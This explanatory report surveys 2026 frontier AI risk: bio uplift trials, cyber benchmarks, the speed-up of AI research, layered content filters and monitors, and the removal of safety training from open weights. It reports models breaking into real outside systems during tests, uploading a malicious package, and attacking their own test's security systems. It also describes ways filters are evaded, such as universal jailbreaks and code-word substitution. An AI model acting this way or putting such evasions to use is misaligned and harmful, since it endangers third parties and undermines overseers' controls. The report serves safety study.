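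A better explanation is that whoever writes an exam question has already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant details and confirmed that there is an answer. A novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong, or may leave out the detail that matters. Laboratory evidence is also messy. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests, built on images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations.

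Novices are also poorly equipped to catch a model's mistakes. A score of 61% is far above the experts' baseline, but about four in ten answers were still wrong. When participants in the trial asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials. The group with models submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but asked for the right ones at a similar rate. An expert might have spotted the errors and benefited much more from the same advice.

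Errors also add up over a long project. If a novice with a model has a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right, and one failure ruins the whole attempt, the chance of finishing is only about 35%. A test that scores each answer separately would record 90%. The trial allowed unlimited attempts, which reduces this effect, but each new attempt used up some of the eight weeks.

Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment is more useful than reading about it. During the trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

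A second uplift study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also compared novices with models to novices with only the internet, but all of the work took place on a computer. The novices with models clearly outperformed the other group, and even outperformed experts. The two studies are compatible because a model can bring a novice up to expert level at answering a question about an experiment without making the novice much better at carrying it out.

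The gap may not be permanent. The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may give fewer wrong answers or be better at drawing the necessary details out of a confused user. It is also unclear how well the trial matches a real attempt. A real attacker might have years, a team and a partly trained member, all of which would raise the chance of success. But the participants had a well-stocked laboratory and did not need to hide, and an attacker might not have those advantages. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by an organiser of the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

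The essay recommends running a new trial every six months to check how informative the written tests are, because rigorous studies take too long to fit between a model's completion and its release. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run the trials, with cost secondary. It also calls for work to begin now on trials of expert uplift, which will be substantially harder to design. Expert trials would bear most directly on Critical and CB-2, since a study of undergraduates can't show whether a model would help a trained virologist create something new.

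## Could the models carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research?

The strongest models can carry out serious cyberattacks in laboratory tests. They have taken over a simulated company network from start to finish, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system without expert guidance. The public tests mostly leave out defenders who watch for intruders and respond, so they are much weaker evidence of how models would fare against well-run organisations. In AI research, models speed up the work of human researchers, and the main dispute is whether Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast as before.

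### Cyber tests, from puzzles to networks

The least realistic tests are security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and read it. Grading is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. The UK AI Security Institute has a set of 95 puzzles at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The harder ones involve working out what a program does without its source code, breaking encryption, or exploiting errors in how a program uses memory.

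Someone designed each puzzle to be solved, so there is always a way in. The model doesn't have to choose a target, stay hidden or use one break-in to reach the next machine. The best models also solve almost all of the puzzles. For its own test, OpenAI picked 63 challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 96.7%. OpenAI had retired the test by September.

Other tests use known flaws in real software. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce flaws that have been fixed in open-source projects. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives the flawed code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, then tries to use the bug to take control of the program. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full marks for running arbitrary code. These tests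 leave out most of the work of discovering a flaw, but they show whether an attacker could exploit one after its disclosure, which is a danger for anyone slow to install updates.

Scores on such tests depend heavily on the rules. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, gives no partial credit, and requires the model to use the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

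Models' memory of known flaws can also inflate the results. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. In response, OpenAI built a version of the benchmark that uses only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it found and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) during the test.

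FrontierCyber, a test by the security firm Irregular, is closer to real hacking. The model gets a current, off-the-shelf product and a goal, with no planted flaw and no guarantee that the goal is achievable. The testers still sometimes remove a layer of protection. One of the successes highlighted in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an attack on a common browser, but the browser's content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, was switched off. An attacker would need a second flaw to compromise the browser as people normally use it.

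Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can combine all these skills. The AI Security Institute's main range has 32 steps and about 20 machines. The model starts without any passwords and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. But nobody defends or monitors the network, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

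A second range adds some protection, including antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts but never finished. The institute judged from these results that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, if it already had access and was told to attack. Real company networks are larger and more complicated than either range.

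Most of these tests also leave out human help, so they understate the danger. OpenAI points out that in most AI-assisted searches for flaws, a human researcher steers the model towards promising areas and away from dead ends. A skilled criminal could do the same, so a model that fails alone might succeed with guidance.

### How the public judgement changed in 2026

In spring, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview performed at a similar level. They scored 71.4% and 68.6% on its expert puzzles, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had scored 52.4%. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. No other model had completed it.

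Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, so access did not correspond to ability. The institute concluded that hacking skill was emerging as a by-product of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer can't prevent a model from gaining this skill just by not training it to hack.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed in July, scored 95.0% on the institute's expert puzzles and completed the network attack in seven of ten attempts. OpenAI's card lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in the same comparison, well above its 71.4% from spring. The institute may have changed the puzzles or the computing allowed, so scores are safer to compare only within one round of testing.

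OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity but below Critical. A model would be rated Critical if it could exploit "many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided or devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI tested for this by having Sol try to exploit widely used software, including browsers, for days at a time. Sol found promising memory errors and gained partial control in some cases, but never produced a complete working attack. It was weakest at judging which leads deserved more effort.

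That was reasonable evidence against a Critical rating, though a failed search doesn't prove that a better-equipped one would also fail. Sol was already finding dangerous flaws. In Irregular's tests for the July card, it found one in a widely used database system that let users with read-only access change or delete data.

The judgement changed within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating.

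The main evidence came from two long experiments, one on a browser and one on an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or influence its direction. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. In the browser experiment, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections and run code on the computer. The experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system experiment, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

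Scores on other tests rose sharply too.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, with four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack current products with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
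| CyScenarioBench | Complete attacks with many stages (average success rate) | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Solve short evasion tasks (average success rate) | 51% | 52% |

Astra got much better at breaking in but barely improved at evasion, the skill that active defenders would test most. Success on an undefended network may therefore not carry over to a defended one.

Astra solved none of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's finding that no fully hardened target was compromised is consistent with OpenAI's two successes, since the targets were different and the conditions may have been too. But outsiders can't tell which differences mattered, because OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations while the makers fixed the flaws. That secrecy is justified, though readers can't yet verify the most important evidence for the Critical rating.

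OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical and describes them as its most capable yet for cybersecurity. Anthropic's August Risk Report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to address them anyway. The rise in scores supports him, because a threat can grow quickly while the main risk assessment leaves it out.

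### When tests reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real outside systems. OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while taking the ExploitGym test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its system isolation, network controls and monitoring. It says the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

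Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

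The incidents are stronger evidence that models can break into real organisations than any simulation is. But they don't provide a success rate, and the victims may have been much easier targets than a bank or power company.

OpenAI based a new test on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be a similar test.

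Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August Risk Report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating covers harm from the model's own misbehaviour, so it is of little use for judging the risk from criminals who use the model. Anthropic published the report in mid-August, before it had finished disclosing the incidents, so the incidents can't fully account for the higher rating.

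### How to measure automated AI research

If models could do AI research, each generation could help build the next one faster, and developers and governments would have less time to prepare. Developers estimate how close this is by giving models research tasks, asking staff how much AI helps them, and tracking how fast new models improve.

OpenAI's most realistic research task uses 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which is below the score that OpenAI associates with its High level. In another task, the model gets one powerful chip and tries to speed up the training of a small language model. The score is the percentage of the original training time saved, and the best human solution scores about 72%.

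A third task gives the model five hours to improve a small open-weight model by choosing its training data and methods. A score of zero means no improvement, and a score of one means matching the version that the small model's developer had tuned to follow instructions. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 but often relied on a narrow set of strategies.

All these tasks have a definite goal and a quick way to check progress, but much of a researcher's job is deciding which questions to pursue. OpenAI also acknowledges that success with a small model does not show that an AI could design and run a frontier-scale training project. According to OpenAI's summary, METR used other evidence when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

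OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in September but rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in November, and Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this. High means that a model gives help comparable to a strong mid-career engineer's. A model could reach that level while people still chose the research questions and checked the answers.

Staff estimates cover the whole job, including parts that no test captures, but people are bad at judging how much a tool helps them. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR had expected gains in speed to overstate gains in value. For example, someone who uses AI to finish ten minor tasks in an afternoon has worked quickly but may have added little.

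A controlled trial would be better, with some people using AI and others working without it. METR ran such trials on software developers until the results became unreliable. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so results from the remaining participants would understate its usefulness. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.

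Another method estimates productivity from the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. Kwa assumed that each line is as useful and concise as before. If models write three lines where a person would have written one, the real gain is much smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

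A capability index measures the results of AI research instead of relying on self-reports. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Anthropic has its own version. Analysts plot models' scores against time and compare the slopes for different periods. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. However, scores also rise when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so a steeper slope alone doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration.

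### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic says its models have not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of research. In August, it said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low".

The private version of the same report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to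 the public than "less than two".

METR reviewed the Risk Report as part of a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

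Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. The lower figure might be because Anthropic's older models scored lower than they should have, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

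The 1.9 figure also covers improvement from every cause. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. By a rough calculation, 80% of the extra 0.9 would mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. So even if overall progress has doubled, AI alone may not have doubled it.

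Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic decided, days after METR's study appeared, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. METR reached a milder conclusion about the models of mid-July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

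The evidence is too uncertain to show that the pace of progress has doubled, and benchmarks with clear answers may not reflect progress on messier work. But Anthropic also lacked the strong evidence it needed to say that the pace had not doubled. An early warning is most useful before the danger is certain, so a plausible case that the threshold had been crossed should have been enough to trigger the warning. Anthropic could have treated the threshold as crossed without claiming that catastrophe was likely. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes a late warning more dangerous.

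Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Full publication might not have settled the question either, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain about it.

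## How does content filtering work in a deployed model?

Content filtering is a series of checks, most of which run between the user's request and the end of the answer. Separate classifiers examine the prompt, the answer and sometimes the model's internal activity, and they can stop the answer partway through. The classifiers work alongside filtered training data, trained refusals, account reviews and trusted access.

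The July card for GPT-5.6 describes each of these layers, and OpenAI kept the same safeguards for the versions it released in August. To see how the layers work together, suppose someone asks GPT-5.6 Sol why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. OpenAI gives this kind of troubleshooting as an example of dual-use help, which could serve either a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon.

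### What the model has learned

Developers can start preventing dangerous answers before training by filtering the data. OpenAI filters its training data to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material. The only specific example in the card is sexual content involving minors. The card doesn't specify whether OpenAI also removed hazardous virology material, but Sol's high scores on virology tests suggest that a lot of it remained.

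OpenAI then trains the model on examples of dangerous requests, drawn from real traffic, synthetic conversations and mixtures of the two. Since GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as the safety policy allows. If asked about the failing experiment, Sol might explain in general terms how scientists grow viruses and suggest talking to a biosafety officer, but leave out the specific fix. This approach suits dual-use questions because the model can't verify who is asking. If it could only help fully or refuse, misjudging the user's intent would mean either helping an attacker or turning away a scientist.

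OpenAI trains these refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Suppose the model wrongly answers 10% of dangerous requests and the classifiers miss 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous requests get past both, compared with 10% if they fail on exactly the same requests.

### Checks while the model answers

A fast classifier first checks whether the conversation relates to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, without having to judge whether the request is dangerous. A question about pasta gets no further check, but the virus question goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model compares Sol's answer with a written taxonomy of threats, decides which category it belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if the policy treats that category as high-risk.

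Using two models saves computing power. For example, if the topic classifier flagged 2% of messages, the slower safety reasoner would have to process only one message in 50. But the safety reasoner never processes messages the topic classifier misses, so it makes sense to set the classifier to flag too much.

Sol and Terra have another check that Luna, the cheapest model in the family, lacks. As a model generates text, it produces internal numbers called activations. OpenAI trains activation classifiers to recognise patterns in these numbers that indicate harmful content may be coming. When a classifier detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then either resumes or ends.

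Activation classifiers need little extra compute because they use activations the model already produces. They may also be harder to evade with code words, since calling a virus "the recipe" changes the text but not necessarily the model's internal representation of the subject. However, activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one.

The filters also enforce a stricter policy than the model's own training. Sol might troubleshoot the virus experiment, advise on improving a method for growing a toxin, or run a large automated search for software flaws, but the filters can still block the response. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. ChatGPT and Codex users can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

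### How much the filters catch

OpenAI published recall figures for the whole two-tier system and for prompts and answers separately.

| Area | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked the test examples. OpenAI chose these examples for their difficulty, so recall is probably higher on more obvious requests. But the set includes only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI has found or imagined, so recall could be lower against an attacker with a new method.

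Checking both prompts and answers seems to help much more in biology than in cybersecurity. If the figures in each row come from the same examples, adding the prompt check to the answer check raises recall by about five percentage points in biology but by less than one in cybersecurity, so the two cybersecurity checks must miss nearly all the same cases. One plausible reason is that cyberattack and defence look alike. A company testing its own server and a criminal breaking into someone else's may send the same prompt and need the same answer.

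OpenAI argues that a filter with 80.6% recall can still help prevent severe harm from a model that can find serious software flaws, because such harm takes many successful steps. A cyberattack with an AI agent involves dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and a novice making a biological weapon would need repeated troubleshooting. If a filter caught 80.6% of harmful answers at random, an attacker who needed ten of them and had one try at each would have less than a one in ten million chance of getting all ten.

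Real filters don't fail at random, though, because a disguise that works once will probably work again. A universal jailbreak could therefore let an attacker complete all ten steps, which is why OpenAI worries much more about universal jailbreaks than about single failures. The argument for layered filtering depends on how hard such jailbreaks are to find, which recall doesn't measure.

OpenAI has also begun testing its filters on requests for help with new biological threats, which its Critical threshold covers. Red teamers attempted six tasks based on secret scenarios, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and plans to add more scenarios.

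BioTIER, an outside test from SecureBio, contains requests that a model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures aren't comparable with the recall figures above, because the requests are different and BioTIER also counts evasive answers as refusals. In its assessment of Sol, SecureBio noted that the answers that got through varied widely in risk.

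### Account review and trusted access

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. One question about a failing virus experiment means little, but a user who asks a more specific version every day looks more suspicious. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may run a deeper automated review and sometimes have a person examine it. The company can then add monitoring, apply stricter filters, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It doesn't publish the levels that trigger each step, and they vary by product.

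Reviewing accounts is harder when another company builds a product on OpenAI's model, because thousands of people may use the model through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

Filters can also block someone with a good reason to ask, and trusted access addresses this problem. If the person with the failing virus experiment works at a vaccine laboratory, the laboratory can apply to Trusted Access for Biology Research. OpenAI reviews the institution and its intended use before allowing riskier answers. The cybersecurity programme also accepts individuals, who must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security. The added security makes sense because a stolen account with trusted access would be valuable to an attacker. Both programmes continue monitoring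 users and still block the most dangerous help.

OpenAI has measured how much trusted access changes the share of cybersecurity tasks that GPT-6 Astra completes. The table shows the results with the model's standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders.

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
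| Simulating attacks to test defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced and arbitrary cyber tasks, a rate that is low by design. Daybreak Blue therefore restores most of the help that defenders need while still blocking most requests outside its purpose. It also makes vetting a critical safeguard, because anyone who passes gets a model that is far more useful for writing exploits.

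### What changed with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, kept the same filter design, but OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI reports that, in its tests, the share of safe responses to severe biology prompts rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, and the share for dual-use prompts rose from 91.1% to 97.0%.

OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter policy that it can switch on for high-risk accounts. Under that policy, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber help it would normally give. Suspicious behaviour by an account can now change how the model itself responds, so account monitoring and the model's refusals are less separate than before. OpenAI also expanded the context its monitoring covers for these users, which should make it easier to spot an attack spread over several conversations.

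Astra's other new layer, a misalignment monitor, watches for harmful actions that the user did not request, such as deleting data or sending private files elsewhere. It reads the model's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. It runs alongside the model without holding up each step, so harm can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI warns. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. For example, some requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 went on sale, presents protections against misuse and misalignment as parts of one defence.

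According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that its models had become less resistant to jailbreaks with GPT-6.2, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. SecureBio's tests show one way a partial answer can still help an attacker. An early version of the model, which OpenAI later fixed, rarely refused to help evade DNA screening. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and carried on helping. SecureBio points out that the user could apply the same method to a dangerous sequence.

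OpenAI also strengthened its protections against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model may learn the original's skills without inheriting its filters. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes defences that protect individual requests and responses, and others that find coordinated campaigns. It emphasises protecting the model's exact reasoning, which OpenAI considers important for cyber safety.

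### Anthropic's fallback and Constitutional Classifiers

When Anthropic's filters flag a request to Claude Fable, a less capable model answers it. OpenAI's apps offer something similar, but the user has to choose to retry. A false positive does less harm under Anthropic's approach, because a biology student with an innocent question still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The approach is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it.

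The research behind Anthropic's filters began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Training a filter is hard mainly because it needs many examples, while real requests for help with weapons are rare and attackers keep inventing new ways to disguise them. Sharma and colleagues solved this by having a language model write the examples.

The researchers started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. It might allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. A model used the list to generate many prompts and answers of each kind. The researchers then produced more examples by translating these into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers. The second classifier updates its prediction with each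 new piece of text, so it can stop an answer before the dangerous part appears. The developer can respond to a new threat by changing the constitution and generating new training data.

The researchers tested the system with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The attack success rate was 86% for the model alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The test used a fixed set of prompts, whereas a determined person would adapt after being blocked. Participants in a later public challenge found a universal jailbreak.

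The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), fixes a weakness in checking only the model's answer. An attacker can tell the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer reads like a recipe. The new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes the substitution easier to spot.

Checking all traffic this way would take a lot of compute, so a small classifier screens everything first and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system also used simple classifiers that run on the model's activations. Altogether, it needed about one-fortieth of the compute required to run the new classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05% of production requests. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of red teaming.

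By July 2026, OpenAI was also using activation classifiers and a low-compute first check that escalates to a more compute-intensive one. The two companies express their rules differently. Anthropic's published method turns written rules into training examples, while OpenAI's safety reasoner applies a taxonomy of threats as it evaluates each answer.

### Filters that customers control

Many people use these models through another company's product, and that company may choose some of the filter settings, mostly those for offensive or upsetting content. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rated prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high severity. By default, it blocked content rated medium or high. Customers could adjust the thresholds but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off.

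In 2025, Google let developers who used Gemini adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. The filters blocked content based on the probability that it was harmful, regardless of how severe the harm would be. A filter set to block only high-probability content could therefore let through something very harmful if the classifier was unsure. Google turned these adjustable filters off by default for Gemini 2.5, but protections against the worst material, such as content that endangers children, were always on.

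Customers can also run their own filter, called a guard model. Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is a small language model that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. It receives a list of forbidden categories along with the text, so a customer can change the list without retraining the model. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, from 2025, adds a "controversial" label for content that some customers would block and others would allow. One version checks an answer as the main model writes it, and another checks the full text once it is complete.

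OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a policy written by the customer and reasons about whether a given text breaks it. A game company could use it to ban cheating tips without first collecting thousands of examples. But reasoning is slow and needs a lot of computation. OpenAI said at the release that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. It also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

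OpenAI describes the safety reasoner in GPT-5.6 as similar to the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which researchers can download to study the kinds of mistakes it makes. This gives outsiders a rare look at how part of a commercial filter works. They can't reproduce the production filter, because OpenAI trained that version specially and keeps its detailed policy private.

### When anyone can download the model

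All these filters depend on someone choosing to run them. A company that sells access to a model can route every request through its own servers and ban accounts, but it loses that control once it releases the model's weights (its parameters).

The model's trained refusals remain, but they are easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 on a small amount of further training for Meta's largest model of the time, after which it refused very few harmful requests. Such training is cheap because the model already has the knowledge, so the training only has to remove the refusals.

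Filtering the training data could prevent the model from gaining that knowledge in the first place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. The filter used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

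The filtered models did little better than guessing on the most reliable questions about biological threats, and filtering did not harm their general abilities. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by earlier methods, which adjust a model after its main training. An attacker would therefore need a large collection of dangerous text and the means to train on it, far more than $200 and a few examples.

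However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Someone can supply some of what the filter removed by giving the model the right scientific papers or connecting it to a search engine. Larger models might also work out missing facts from related science. The experiment used fairly small models, so it can't rule this out.

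Other experiments suggest that the results depend on how precise the filter is. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest effect, in which filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on questions about dangerous weapons. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens damaged neighbouring subjects less than removing documents did. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability would have taken about 7,000 times as much computing power as without filtering.

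That trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models was tiny by frontier standards. Some knowledge is also useful for both medicine and weapons, and even precise filtering can't remove it for only one of them. A model that never learned how respiratory viruses grow couldn't help the attacker with the failing experiment or the vaccine laboratory. A developer that keeps control of its model can instead leave the knowledge in, block the attacker, and give the laboratory trusted access.

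## How do models answer ordinary harmful and harmless requests?

Leading models respond acceptably to most everyday requests about violence, hatred, sex or crime, and they seldom refuse harmless ones. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, which used deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest on graphic gore and long conversations about self-harm. OpenAI expected violations to be rare in ordinary use, with disallowed sexual content in about 70 of every 100,000 replies.

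Ordinary requests need a different kind of test from requests about weapons or hacking. Almost any model can write a threat or a racist joke, so testers look at how it responds when someone asks for one, rather than whether it is capable of writing one. They also look at how it responds when a user in distress needs a careful answer.

### How an answer gets its grade

The developer starts with a written policy for each subject. A policy on self-harm might allow a model to discuss suicidal feelings and suggest a crisis line, but forbid it to describe a method. The tester sends the model a prompt, and a second model, called a grader, compares the answer with the policy. The score is the share of answers that pass. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also considers the model's actions, so a harmless reply would still fail if the model also used a connected tool to do something harmful.

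Automatic graders can check far more answers than people could read, but they also flag some acceptable answers as violations. These false positives distort the results most when violations are rare. If 20 of 100,000 answers are violations, and a grader flags all 20 plus 10 acceptable answers, a third of the flagged answers are false positives. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

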